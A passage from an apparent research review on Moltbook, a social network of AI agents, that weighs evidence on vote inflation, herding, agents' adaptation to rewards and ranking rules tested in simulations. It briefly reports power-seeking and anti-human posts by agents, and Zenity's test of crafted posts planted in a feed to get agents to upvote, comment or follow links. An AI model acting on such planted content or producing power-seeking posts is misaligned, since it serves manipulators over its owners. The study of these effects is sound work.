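A few enormous posts could also account for most of the 64.3%. The top ten posts on Jiang's list had a combined 1.33 million upvotes. All posts up to 10 February had about 1.93 million, as estimated from averages in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). If the ten posts still had their January counts, they held about 69% of that total, and the seven whose titles name Shellraiser, KingMolt or the cryptocurrency $SHIPYARD held about half of it. PropensityLabs doesn't list all the flagged accounts, but if the accounts behind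 these three names were among them, they would supply most of the 64.3%.

PropensityLabs' other figures give some idea of what remains without the outliers. Flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as unflagged ones and about twice as many comments. If the first figure compares averages among the 1,000 posts, the flagged posts' share of the upvotes in that group was

(93 × 1.5) ÷ (93 × 1.5 + 907) ≈ 13%

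Most of the 64.3% would then have gone to other posts by the same accounts, which Gemini either did not flag or did not read. If the figure instead compares typical posts, a few very large flagged posts could account for more of that share, but the typical flagged post's advantage would still be only 1.5.

The figures for authors show a similar gap. The average flagged account would need about 345 times as many upvotes as the average unflagged one to produce the 64.3%, yet PropensityLabs reports that flagged accounts had only about twice as much karma. Either the karma comparison uses a more select group of accounts, or a few accounts produce almost all of the difference in upvotes.

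Even the factor of 1.5 doesn't show that power-seeking helps a post succeed, since nobody counted power-seeking posts among the tens of thousands with few votes. If 9% of those were also power-seeking, such posts reached the top 1,000 no more often than others, but if only 1% were, power-seeking posts were about nine times as common in the top 1,000 as among the posts with few votes.

Evidence that mild posts did well has the same weakness. Li found that posts following Moltbook's own suggestions, such as telling how the agent had helped its owner, averaged 38 upvotes, compared with eight for other posts. Only 5,585 posts followed the suggestions, so one post with 170,000 upvotes could account for the entire difference.

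### Who wrote the famous posts

Li argues that people were behind most of the stories that made Moltbook famous. An agent that follows its scheduler should post at steady intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each account posted:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

An account with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts scores 0.18. An account with three gaps of half an hour and one of 14.5 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.5. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, 55% scored above 1 and 30% fell in between.

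Li then looked for the earliest post on each of six popular themes. Irregular accounts started talk of machine consciousness, the promotion of cryptocurrencies and a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range. Li attributes the manifestos to people because the manifestos' share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Agents took the phrase "my human" from Moltbook's instructions. The origin of supposed secret languages remained unclear.

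However, irregular posting is weak evidence of a human author. *Form Without Function* found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in March were irregular, but they often acted several times a minute, which suggests scripts. The evidence from the shutdown is also hard to interpret. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first because their owners reconnected them by hand, but elsewhere says that regular accounts surged because they needed no manual help.

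Regular posting doesn't show that an agent chose its message. *When Agents Talk* points out that an owner can configure an agent to spread manipulative content and then leave it to run on a schedule.

Human prompting weakens the claim that agents produce extreme posts on their own. It matters less to the claim that agents reward such posts, because agents could upvote a manifesto no matter who wrote it. This second claim depends on whether the votes were genuine.

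### Unreliable votes and a stuck ranking

The January vote counts are implausibly high. Shellraiser's post had 316,857 upvotes by the end of the month, when only 12,684 agents had created a post or a forum. Many registered agents may have voted without posting, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. One person could therefore cast many votes. For example, Zenity's own accounts cast 14 of the 35 upvotes on one of its test posts.

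The largest upvote counts from January are missing from later data. *Form Without Function* covers the period from the site's launch to 9 March, but the most upvoted post it records has 7,858. Moltbook may have deleted the January posts or removed most of their votes, or the crawl may have missed them. Whatever the cause, a share of upvotes calculated from the January counts is weak evidence of agents' preferences.

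Karma is no more reliable than upvotes. One agent in the *MoltNet* data (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had about 14.6 million karma, more than four times the total upvotes on all posts in the March data. Comparing karma between flagged and unflagged accounts therefore adds little to the comparison of upvotes.

Zenity found posts that had stayed near the top of Moltbook's "hot" list for more than 17 days. Under Reddit's formula, a 17-day-old post would need more than 10³² times as many votes as a new one to rank equally, so Moltbook cannot have been applying that formula as intended. Agents that fetched the list kept receiving the same posts, some of which gathered between 43,000 and 113,000 comments.

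Repeat visits also distorted the vote counts, because a second upvote from the same agent cancelled the first. If an agent upvoted a post on every visit, its vote counted only after an odd number of visits. Repeat comments did not cancel each other, so comment counts could keep growing while upvotes stalled.

During Zenity's research, automated cryptocurrency posts pushed an ordinary new post out of the 15 newest in less than a minute. Zenity estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in that time to enter the top ten of the hot list. Almost no posts could therefore gain readers through votes, and the posts already at the top stayed there regardless of new votes.

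Li's data also suggest that popularity played a small part in how agents discovered one another. When one agent commented on another's post for the first time, the post had fewer than ten upvotes in 85.9% of cases and between 100 and 999 in 0.5%. But most posts had few upvotes, and four accounts that mainly commented on new posts wrote roughly a third of all comments, so ordinary agents may have relied on popular posts somewhat more than these figures suggest.

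False votes can still affect what agents read. Any agent that fetched the hot list received whatever was at the top, whether other agents had liked it or one person had inflated its count. Moltbook's early data are therefore better evidence of what agents were exposed to than of what they approved of.

### Whether agents moved towards what was rewarded

Votes can change what a population writes only if agents respond to them. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether Moltbook agents moved towards their own successful posts. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects are close together. They then divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten, and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest in each group. Their measure of adaptation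 was

net progress = increase in distance from the low-scoring posts − increase in distance from the high-scoring posts

Suppose an agent's next ten posts are 0.05 closer to its earlier successes than the current ten were, and 0.02 further from its failures. Net progress is then 0.02 − (−0.05) = 0.07. A positive figure means the agent has moved towards what earned votes.

Some movement will occur by chance, so the researchers shuffled the scores within each group and repeated the calculation. The real results were centred on zero and almost indistinguishable from the shuffled ones. The same was true when they compared wording instead of meaning. They also tested whether agents that commented on a post later wrote posts more like it, and again found no difference from chance.

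These results count against strong adaptation, but the test could have missed a weak effect. More than half of all posts had no upvotes, so the "successful" posts in many groups may have beaten the others by only a vote or two. The test also required at least two full groups of posts per agent, while the average agent in *MoltNet* wrote seven posts. Many of the most prolific accounts repeated a template, and an account that always posts the same message cannot move in either direction.

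The comment test covered one post at a time. An agent might ignore any single post and still pick up the general tone of a feed, which neither test would detect. PropensityLabs checked whether agents exposed to power-seeking posts went on to write their own, a more specific kind of imitation, and found no sign of it in the first days of data.

Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about rewards. They measured how similar the posts of 9,214 agents were to each agent's description of itself, before and after its most upvoted post. Afterwards, 71% of agents wrote posts less similar to their description, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers interpret this as drift caused by social reward.

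This comparison has no shuffled baseline, and the drop has simpler explanations. Many agents begin with an introduction, which resembles their description, and then move on to other subjects. Feng and colleagues found that similarity declines over an agent's first week. Messages for creating digital tokens also made up 57% of all posts in their data and 96% of those on 9 February. An agent that started posting these messages after its most upvoted post would seem to have drifted from its persona even if votes had no effect. To isolate the effect of votes, the researchers would need to repeat the comparison around a randomly chosen post by each agent.

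The same problem affects the finding that agents post more after a success. Among agents with above-median karma, the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one ranged from about 60% for those with the most karma to about 35% for those near the median. If votes had no effect, the most upvoted post would fall at a random point in an agent's history, and about half of the agent's posts would come after it. Only the most popular agents clearly exceeded that share, and they may have gained their karma by posting for longer.

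Agents can also drift away from a persona without becoming more extreme. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) argues that agreeable content attracts upvotes and that agents shift towards seeking approval, which could make a feed blander. Feng and colleagues likewise found more joy and trust, and much less anger, in agents' posts than in people's posts on Reddit.

Under hostile posts, 13.7% of comments attacked another agent, compared with 3.6% under other posts. This resembles the hostile replies in the simulated forums, although a contentious topic could again make both the post and its comments more hostile. Most hostile comments received no reply, which would keep many quarrels short.

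### Disagreement, toxicity and approval

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether posts with argumentative threads got more upvotes than posts with equally large threads but no arguments. Across 1.5 million posts, they counted the comments that contained words from a list of terms expressing disagreement. After they adjusted for the number of comments and other features of the thread, disagreement had a very small positive association with upvotes, about a tenth as strong as that of thread size. However, a word list is a crude measure of disagreement, and nearly two-thirds of the posts had no comment containing any of the listed words.

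Upvotes also grew more slowly than discussion. On average, they rose as the number of comments to the power 0.79:

upvotes ∝ comments^0.79

A post with ten times as many comments had about 6.2 times as many upvotes, while on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including hidden downvotes, the author's reputation and votes that stop arriving before comments do, but they leave the cause open. One possible explanation is that an agent can comment on a post many times but vote on it only once. In about 40% of the threads with comments that *Form Without Function* examined, a single agent other than the post's author wrote more than half of the comments.

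An author's reputation predicted a post's upvotes better than the number of comments did. The rank correlation with upvotes was 0.48 for the author's karma, 0.46 for followers and 0.32 for comments. Agents may favour well-known authors, but karma would correlate with upvotes even if no voter looked at reputation, because karma comes partly from upvotes and authors of appealing posts get more of both.

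Comparing posts by the same author avoids part of this problem. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found that most toxic accounts on Chirper.ai, an older agent social network with about 65,000 accounts, drew slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts. An account's audience stays roughly the same from post to post, so this is better evidence against a reward for toxicity than a comparison between accounts would be. The toxic and non-toxic posts may still have differed in topic, length or timing.

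### Why unrandomised votes leave the cause open

An extreme post on Moltbook may have many upvotes because agents liked it, saw it more often or followed its vote count, or because their owners wanted it to win. The vote total cannot distinguish these causes and, as on the simulated Weibo, neither can a link between early and later votes.

*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports a study in which communities of agents chose scientific papers, and only some communities could see earlier choices. A paper with a ten-point lead in the first ten visits had a later lead of about 3.1 percentage points when agents could see earlier choices, compared with 0.2 points when they could not. These figures adjust for each paper's overall popularity, so the difference suggests social influence. The researchers then tested the effect of early popularity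 directly by assigning it at random. Moltbook, as a live platform, has no comparison group for isolating social influence.

Making choices visible also concentrated selections, 80% of which went to about 13 papers instead of 23. But the overall ranking of papers hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two conditions. If votes on Moltbook worked the same way, they would have made the most popular posts more dominant without changing which kinds of post agents preferred.

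Zenity ran something closer to an experiment. It copied Moltbook's list of new posts to its own server and replaced one post with a version it had written. It then tested whether agents running on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models would ignore the post, upvote it, comment on it or follow its link. Agents tended to skip or even downvote posts that looked like spam or pushed aggressively for engagement. They responded better to first-person stories, open questions and discussion of how agents are set up.

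Zenity was looking for posts that would get agents to act, and it did not grade them for extremity or vary their vote counts. With the same set-up, researchers could insert a mild or an extreme version of a post into an otherwise identical feed, assign its vote count at random, and measure how much extremity and vote count each affect the agents' votes.

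## Ranking rules tested on simulated agent networks

Outside researchers cannot change how Moltbook ranks posts, but on a simulated platform they can change the ranking rule while keeping the agents the same. In one test of six changes, a chronological feed spread attention far more evenly but strengthened the link between an agent's partisanship and its influence. A feed that promoted constructive posts weakened that link but left attention slightly more concentrated. The link was weak to begin with, and a later experiment suggests that the agents' instructions account for much of it.

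### A platform with three actions

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform on which 500 agents running on GPT-4o mini could only post, repost and follow. They based each agent's persona on a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, using traits such as age, income, religion and party. A language model added an occupation and hobbies.

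At each of 10,000 steps, the program activated one random agent, so each agent had about 20 turns. The program showed the agent five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts, favouring highly reposted posts when choosing the second five. The agent then either reposted something or wrote a post about a news headline. After reposting, it saw the author's biography and follower count and decided whether to follow that author.

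In five runs of this base version, attention became very unequal. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts, and the Gini coefficient was 0.94 for reposts and 0.83 for followers. Agents also formed ties mostly within their own party. The number of cross-party ties minus same-party ties, divided by their total, was −0.84, which means that about 8% of these ties crossed party lines.

The evidence that extreme agents gained influence is much weaker. An agent's partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with its number of followers and 0.09 with the reposts it received, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation between agents in either measure. In one of the five runs, the correlations were 0.01 and 0.03. Among 500 agents, chance alone would often produce a correlation of up to about 0.09 between two unrelated traits, so a single run could barely detect an effect this small. However, both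 correlations were positive in all five runs. The partisanship score also describes the agent's persona, not the content of its posts.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these patterns arise even without recommendation algorithms. But half of the base feed favoured highly reposted posts, so only their chronological version comes close to testing that claim.

### Six changes to the platform

The researchers then made one change at a time and ran each version five times. Four of the changes affected only the five posts from accounts the agent did not follow. The table shows averages over the runs.

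| Version | Followers of the most followed agent | Reposts of the most reposted post | How often agents followed an author after reposting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 203 | 243 | 73.6% |
| Chronological order | 56 | 57 | 69.5% |
| Demoting dominant posts | 132 | 121 | 74.2% |
| Boosting opposing partisans | 188 | 181 | 77.1% |
| Bridging attributes | 168 | 180 | 64.3% |
| Hiding counts | 190 | 169 | 81.5% |
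| Hiding biographies | 192 | 200 | 68.5% |

In the chronological version, the program filled the second half of the feed with the newest posts, so a post's earlier reposts no longer increased its exposure there. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.73 for reposts and 0.51 for followers, the lowest of any version. Posts averaged only 1.1 reposts each, and distributing that many at random would already produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.50. Chronological order therefore removed about half of the inequality in reposts that chance does not explain. Agents still mostly followed their own side, and the correlation between partisanship and influence rose.

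One ranking rule demoted dominant posts by favouring those with few reposts. It reduced the largest follower count by about a third and the largest repost count by half, but had no measurable effect on party segregation or on the advantage of partisan agents.

**Boosting opposing partisans.** The program favoured posts from authors whose politics were further from the reader's. This changed little, because agents still engaged mainly with posts from their own side. Half of the feed still came from accounts they followed, most of which were on that side.

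The bridging attributes rule favoured posts that a text classifier scored highly for traits such as empathy and reasoning. It ranks posts by their wording, whereas some other forms of bridging count approval from opposing groups. It was the only change that substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. Cross-party ties rose from about 8% to 13%. An earlier simulation study, *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), also found that conversation across party lines was more constructive and less toxic with a bridging feed than with two alternative feeds.

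Hiding repost and follower counts from agents barely changed inequality, segregation or the advantage of partisan agents, but agents reposted and followed more. When explaining their choices, agents had often cited follower counts as a sign of an author's influence, so hiding the counts may have removed a reason not to follow someone.

When agents could not see biographies, they followed authors slightly less often, and the network kept much the same structure.

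### Even attention or less extreme influence

Neither of the two most effective changes improved both outcomes. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts stand out more in a chronological feed because the posts around them are more neutral. They did not test this explanation, and the correlation could also have risen because luck mattered less.

The correlation between partisanship and follower count can rise even as extreme agents' advantage in followers shrinks. Suppose that follower counts have a standard deviation of 20 in the base version and 8 in the chronological one. With a correlation of 0.11, an agent whose partisanship is one standard deviation above average would have 0.11 × 20 = 2.2 extra followers in the base version. If the correlation rose to 0.20 in the chronological version, the same agent would have 0.20 × 8 = 1.6 extra followers. These standard deviations are invented,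 but the real spread must have narrowed considerably, because the average number of followers was 6.9 in both versions and the largest count fell from 203 to 56. Comparing the average follower counts of strong and weak partisans would show whether extreme agents gained an audience.

The bridging rule raised inequality only slightly above the baseline, and the most reposted post received fewer reposts. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the increase in inequality to a small set of high-scoring posts. A classifier gives a post the same score for every reader, so the same few posts could fill many feeds, but the researchers did not check whether fewer posts reached readers.

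### Why hiding the counts did so little

This result seems to conflict with the song experiment, in which visible counts changed every model's recommendations. GPT-4o mini was one of those models, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. The two platforms differed in several ways, and nobody has tested which differences matter.

Popularity still affected exposure when the counts were hidden. The program still favoured highly reposted posts in half of the feed, so those posts reached more agents. Follow ties also gave popular accounts more exposure, because an account with 150 followers could appear in 150 agents' feeds whether or not anyone saw its follower count. To separate these influences from the effect of seeing the counts, researchers could also hide the counts in a chronological feed and hold the follower network fixed in some runs.

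These agents also had more than the counts to guide their choices. They read whole posts and had personas with strong political preferences, while agents in the song experiment chose from a list of titles before reading any lyrics. The song agents herded less when they read more lyrics. An agent that already supports one side may also pay little attention to the counts.

The measures may also have missed an effect, because they cannot show whether the same accounts won each time. Hiding the counts could have made the winners more predictable while leaving attention just as unequal. With the counts hidden, the top post's share of all reposts fell from about 4.6% to 2.9%. But the largest repost count fell in all six versions, even the one that only hid biographies, so the base runs may have produced unusually big winners by chance.

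The simulated Weibo offers no second test of hiding counts, because Peng and colleagues showed them in every condition.

### Two news posts at the top of the feed

Larooij and Törnberg changed which posts entered the feed. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) also changed where posts appeared in it. They created 15,000 agents, again on GPT-4o mini, and analysed the 13,835 that reacted to at least one post. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets, newest first, and could like, repost or comment on any of them, or follow the accounts that posted them.

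The control group's feeds contained about one news post in every two feeds. In the other groups, the program replaced random tweets with posts from reputable news outlets:

| Change to the feed | News reactions per agent per step | News as a share of all reactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added under a celebrity's name | 0.347 | 15.0% |
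| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added and moved to first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Moving two posts to the top produced about seven times as many news reactions as adding them at random positions. Doubling the number of added posts produced less than twice as many reactions.

The agents reacted mainly to posts near the top of the feed and showed no particular preference for news. In the control group, 70% of all reactions went to the first three places. Agents reacted to 85% of ordinary posts in first place but to only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or below. News posts at the top drew about as many reactions as other posts there (0.94 compared with 0.99).

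This result is troubling for a vote-ranked feed, because if first place brings reactions to almost any post, then any post that reaches the top, whether a news report or a manifesto, will collect votes and tend to stay there. Li and colleagues did not test this loop, because their agents' reactions did not affect later feeds. In the song task, GPT-4o mini favoured the top of the list only modestly when no counts were visible. Position had a stronger effect in Li and colleagues' simulation, perhaps because their agents could stop after a reaction or two, whereas the song task required each agent to choose four titles.

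Li and colleagues compared part of their experiment with a field study by Yu and colleagues (2024), who had nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. They divided the rise in news' share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed:

- People on YouTube: 16.29 ÷ 11.99 = 1.36
- Agents with two added posts: 6.55 ÷ 4.93 = 1.33
- Agents with four added posts: 10.98 ÷ 9.86 = 1.11

The figures are close, but the comparison is easy to pass. Someone who clicked at random would score 1, because the share of clicks on news would rise exactly as fast as its share of the feed. The outcomes also differed, since people watched videos and agents reacted to tweets. Most importantly, the comparison covers only adding posts. Li and colleagues know of no matching human study of moving news to the top, and they warn that the size of that effect may come from how language models process long prompts.

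### Results that change with the set-up

In other simulations from 2026, recommendations also mattered, but the size of the effect depended on details that have little to do with ranking. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) placed agents' opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. They either added connections between agents who shared contacts or views, or showed each post to extra agents outside its author's network. Both methods generally raised the spread of opinions and their average distance from neutral, by up to 0.12. Both also increased the number of posts agents read, so some of the effect may come from extra reading rather than the choice of posts.

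*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) compared personalised feeds with a chronological one. With a limit of 12 actions per visit, agents were about equally active on all the feeds because they nearly always reached the limit. With a limit of 20, they took 16.9 actions on one personalised feed and 15.6 on the chronological one, both implausibly high for a feed of ten posts. Prompts that asked for more realistic behaviour cut activity to about two actions, and the difference between feeds then narrowed or disappeared. A larger model preserved more of the difference. Depending on the settings, a researcher could have reported that ranking raises activity or that it has no effect.

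Researchers reproduced an earlier simulation in which agents came to share their neighbours' opinions. In a version with a Twitter-like platform, the correlation between neighbours' opinions was 0.41 with GPT-4o mini, but −0.11 with the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

### How far personas drive the result

*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the six-change experiment. It reran the same platform with less detailed personas. The original personas listed the politicians and groups each agent loved or hated, its party and how it had voted. The researchers deleted these lines in stages but kept each agent's ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the issues it cared about.

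With the full personas, almost no follow ties connected agents from different parties. As the researchers removed the partisan lines from the personas, cross-party ties rose towards 21.5%, the share in a study of US legislators on Twitter. The link between an author's partisanship and reposts also weakened. Removing the same lines only from the public biographies made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that hiding biographies barely mattered. An agent's own instructions had far more effect on whom it followed than the information it could read about others.

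The personas also exaggerated the people they represented. Before any interaction, the gap between agents' reported feelings towards the two parties was 15 points wider than in the survey, on a scale of 0 to 100. Every agent called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that a survey records a person's answer but not how much the person cares, and that a persona turns each answer into a standing instruction. They did not test this explanation directly, but in a related test they told half the agents they loved soccer and the other half they hated it. The agents began to divide over soccer as the political lines disappeared, though never as sharply as they had over politics.

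No version of the personas matched all the human data. Removing the love and hate lists made the agents' feelings consistent with the survey but left the network segregated. Removing enough of the persona to integrate the network made the agents' feelings too mild. The human benchmarks are also imperfect, because legislators and people who follow politicians are not typical users.

These results weaken Larooij and Törnberg's conclusion that the problems may be rooted in the architecture of social media. Ranking rules may have seemed ineffective because the personas were so partisan that agents ignored everything else. Retesting all six changes with milder personas would check this explanation.

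Models can also understate disagreement. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that agents running on models trained to be helpful and harmless often drift towards consensus where people would keep arguing. Such errors matter more when designers use simulated users to optimise a platform. *PolicySim* (2026) searches algorithmically for the interventions that best meet a chosen goal, and such a search could settle on a rule that works only because of a quirk in the agents.

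### When agents are the subject

Many of these objections concern what simulated users can show about people, so they matter less for a platform whose users really are language model agents. If agents react mainly to the first three posts in their prompt, they model a person scrolling poorly, but their behavior still shows how an agent handles a feed. Similarly, a prompt sentence that makes a simulated voter too partisan is an error in a study of voters, but when an agent's owner puts that sentence in its configuration file, it is part of the network being studied. Usman and Williamson take this approach and limit their claims about vote-ranked feeds to populations of agents.

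The simulated agents must still resemble the deployed ones. Few owners are likely to give a forum agent a voting record and a list of politicians it hates, so the partisan divisions in these experiments may be rare on a network like Moltbook. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and more capable models herded less in the song experiment. Action limits and prompt wording also matter, but researchers can copy them from the platform they want to study.

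Researchers who study agents for their own sake also face measurement problems. In a preliminary experiment, Usman and Williamson used two language models to label the stance of agents' posts on a piece of misinformation. The two sets of labels matched in only 43.6% of cases and gave different directions for the effect, so the researchers declined to rank the interventions they tried.

Most of these simulations also run every agent on the same model, so they cannot show differences between models in a mixed network. Roytburg and Ippolito ran 214 simulations with personas from real Moltbook accounts and assigned different models to the same personas. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, while those on Mistral's Magistral Small received less than their share. When four models shared the platform, the model explained 31.7% of the variation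 in comments per post and the persona explained 5.6%. A feed that ranks posts by comments could therefore favour one model's writing style, and a test with a single model would not detect this.

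## Other ranking rules that could weaken the loop

Several other ranking rules have support from theory or from experiments with people, but researchers have rarely tested them on populations of agents. Some would reduce the influence of visible votes on later votes. Others would reduce the advantage that extreme posts may have in winning votes, or in turning votes into a high rank. None would make agents less inclined to imitate what they read, but any rule that changes the top of the feed changes which posts they can imitate.

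### Blind first votes

A platform could hide a new post's vote count and leave it out of the ranking until a set number of agents, say 100, have judged the post. This would weaken the first step of the loop, because a few lucky early votes could no longer attract more.

The independent world in Music Lab is the main precedent for hiding popularity signals. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) describes another, Wu and Huberman's comparison of a platform that displayed earlier ratings with one that hid them until the user had voted. Ratings tended to follow regular patterns when users could not see earlier ones. Community Notes, the system in which users of X write and rate corrections to misleading posts, has also used blind ratings to judge how reliable its raters are. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) explains that the system initially judged raters only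 on the first five ratings of each note, made within 48 hours. The note had no public label by then and the platform had not yet released the ratings, so raters could not build a good record by copying others.

Herding can resume once the counts appear, but it then builds on votes that agents cast without seeing them. If 100 agents choose blind between two equally appealing posts and later agents follow the vote shares, as in Pólya's urn, about 95% of final shares lie between 36% and 64%. If the urn instead starts with one vote for each post, the final shares can land almost anywhere. When agents favor the leading post by more than its vote share, whichever post leads when the counts appear will usually win. A post with a 10% edge in appeal would be leading at that point only about two times in three.

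The rule fails if the feed still reveals which posts are popular. Hiding counts did little in Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform, where reposts still determined much of the feed. The blind voters must also be a representative sample. *GuessTheKarma* (2018), which presents a game for collecting judgements free of social influence, warns that people can distort popularity by recruiting others to rate particular items. The platform should therefore choose the blind voters at random.

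Blind voting also requires agents to do a lot of reading. Moltbook's posts had averaged about three votes each by October 2026, so 50 blind votes per post would require roughly 16 times as much voting.

### Random places in the feed

Search engines that rank pages by popularity put new pages at the bottom, where few people find them, so even good ones stay unpopular. In *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005) proposed putting pages that nobody has seen into a separate pool. Each position in the results goes to a random page from the pool with probability *r*, and otherwise to the next most popular page. They recommend *r* = 0.1, with the option of reserving first place for the most popular page.

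This rule also acts on the first step by giving posts without votes a chance to earn some. The drawback is that random pages displace pages users are known to like, and many new pages are poor. In simulations, 10% randomness gave most of the benefit in many kinds of community.

Pandey and colleagues also tested a simpler version on a joke website with 962 volunteers over 45 days. One group saw jokes ranked strictly by popularity, while the other saw new jokes inserted just below twentieth place. The share of "funny" votes was about 60% higher in the second group. Each condition had only one group, so luck in the early votes may explain part of the difference.

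Inserting random posts below twentieth place would probably fail with agents. In the news experiment by Li and colleagues, agents reacted to fewer than 1% of posts in eleventh place or lower, so random posts would need places near the top. Frequent visits would provide many such places. If 5,000 agents each fetched 25 posts 48 times a day, and a tenth of the places went to randomly chosen new posts, each of 10,000 new posts would appear 60 times on average.

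Roytburg and Ippolito also use randomness, by adding noise to each agent's feed. At the noise level they use, a post with ten times as many net votes as another of the same age ranks above it in only about 55% of feeds. That much noise prevents agents from herding on one post, but it also discards most of the information in the votes.

Filling places in a feed with randomly chosen posts favors the accounts that post most. Hackerclaw, which wrote about a tenth of early posts on Moltbook, would have received about a tenth of these places. Choosing an account at random first, and then one of its posts, would prevent this unless one person runs many accounts.

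### Votes divided by exposure

A post at the top of a feed collects votes partly because more agents see it. Ranking posts by votes per view removes that advantage, which again weakens the first step of the loop.

Suppose agents who see post A upvote it 20% of the time, and those who see post B upvote it 18% of the time, regardless of the vote counts. After 50 views each, by luck, B has 12 upvotes and A has 8. From then on, the post in first place gets 80% of the views. The table gives the expected results after 1,000 more views.

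| Ranking rule | A: votes and views | B: votes and views |
|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 48 from 250 | 156 from 850 |
| Votes ÷ views | 108 from 550 | 102 from 550 |

Under raw votes, B stays on top and its lead grows from 4 votes to 108. Under the corrected rule, B also starts on top, with a rate of 24% to A's 16%. But B's rate falls towards 18% as views accumulate, while A's rises towards 20%. The two rates meet at 18.7% after 500 further views, and A then takes first place.

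These are averages, and the difference in appeal is small. With 550 views each, the better post would have the higher rate in only about 80% of runs. Raising that to 95% would take about 2,100 views each.

The corrected rule also needs smoothing, because a new post with one vote from two views would have a rate of 50% and outrank both. One solution is to add imaginary views and votes to every post:

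score = (votes + 10) ÷ (views + 100)

The new post then scores 10.8%. But smoothing slows the correction, so in the example A would overtake B after about 1,850 further views instead of 500.

Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017), in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, tested exposure correction on 1,621 people. Each participant saw ten science stories, read one and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers estimated a story's quality as its recommendations divided by the number of times people had opened it. They ran four parallel worlds of about 100 people for each of four designs:

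| Order of the list | Recommendations shown | Average share of the top story | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| Estimated quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| Estimated quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random | No | 19% | 0.35 |

Under the popularity ranking, a different story won in each world, and two of the winners were of low quality. When the list ranked stories by estimated quality and showed recommendations, the winners came from the same two good stories, and unpredictability was significantly lower than under the popularity ranking. One theoretical explanation, from *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014), is that a popularity ranking uses social influence twice, through the visible counts and through position.

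The experiment probably overstates how predictable a single platform would become. Abeliuk and colleagues pooled data from all 16 worlds to estimate quality, so every quality-ranked world had the same order at any given moment. A real platform has only its own data, and chance events early on affect its quality estimates.

How a ranking rule counts views matters for sensational posts. If agents choose what to read by title, a startling title attracts extra readers. Dividing a post's votes by the number of times agents opened it removes that advantage and also weakens the second step of the loop, while dividing by the number of times its title appeared leaves the advantage in place.

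When agents receive whole posts in one prompt, the program can record which posts it supplied but not which ones affected the model. The platform would therefore have to weight each appearance by position. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a post in eleventh place that drew reactions from 2% of agents would have done better for its position than a post in first place that drew reactions from 80%. The platform could get the data for these weights by shuffling part of the feed. Without shuffling, researchers need statistical methods such as the one in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019), which estimates the effects of position and earlier votes together.

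Correcting for exposure also doesn't remove the effect of visible counts. In Abeliuk's experiment, neither position nor visible recommendations detectably changed whether people recommended a story after opening it, but agents may differ. If seeing high counts makes agents more likely to vote for a post they have read, a leading post's rate will still be too high, so exposure correction would work best with counts hidden.

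### Working downvotes and verified voters

All of these rules assume that votes express the voters' judgement, but votes on Moltbook often did not. *Form Without Function* found that even among comments, only 1,084 of 6.7 million had received a downvote.

Working downvotes would act on the second step of the loop by lowering the rank of posts that attract both attention and disapproval. Getting agents to downvote may require little more than adding an explicit step to their checklist, since such a step got Moltbook agents to follow the advice to upvote. The ranking formula would also have to use the proportion of upvotes, as Miller's alternative to Reddit's formula does. Otherwise, a contested post could make up for its downvotes by drawing more votes overall.

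Downvotes would give hostile groups another tool, so it would matter more who the voters are. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that a simple program could register millions of agents, because Moltbook had no limit on how fast agents could be registered and no way to check whether an agent was AI. Gizmodo's *It Turns Out Social Media for AI Agents Is a Security Nightmare* reports that just over 16,000 of 1.5 million accounts were verified. Zenity's researchers easily got around a limit of one agent per person, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents*. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found clusters of puppet accounts that promoted digital tokens, which suggests that a few operators ran many agents.

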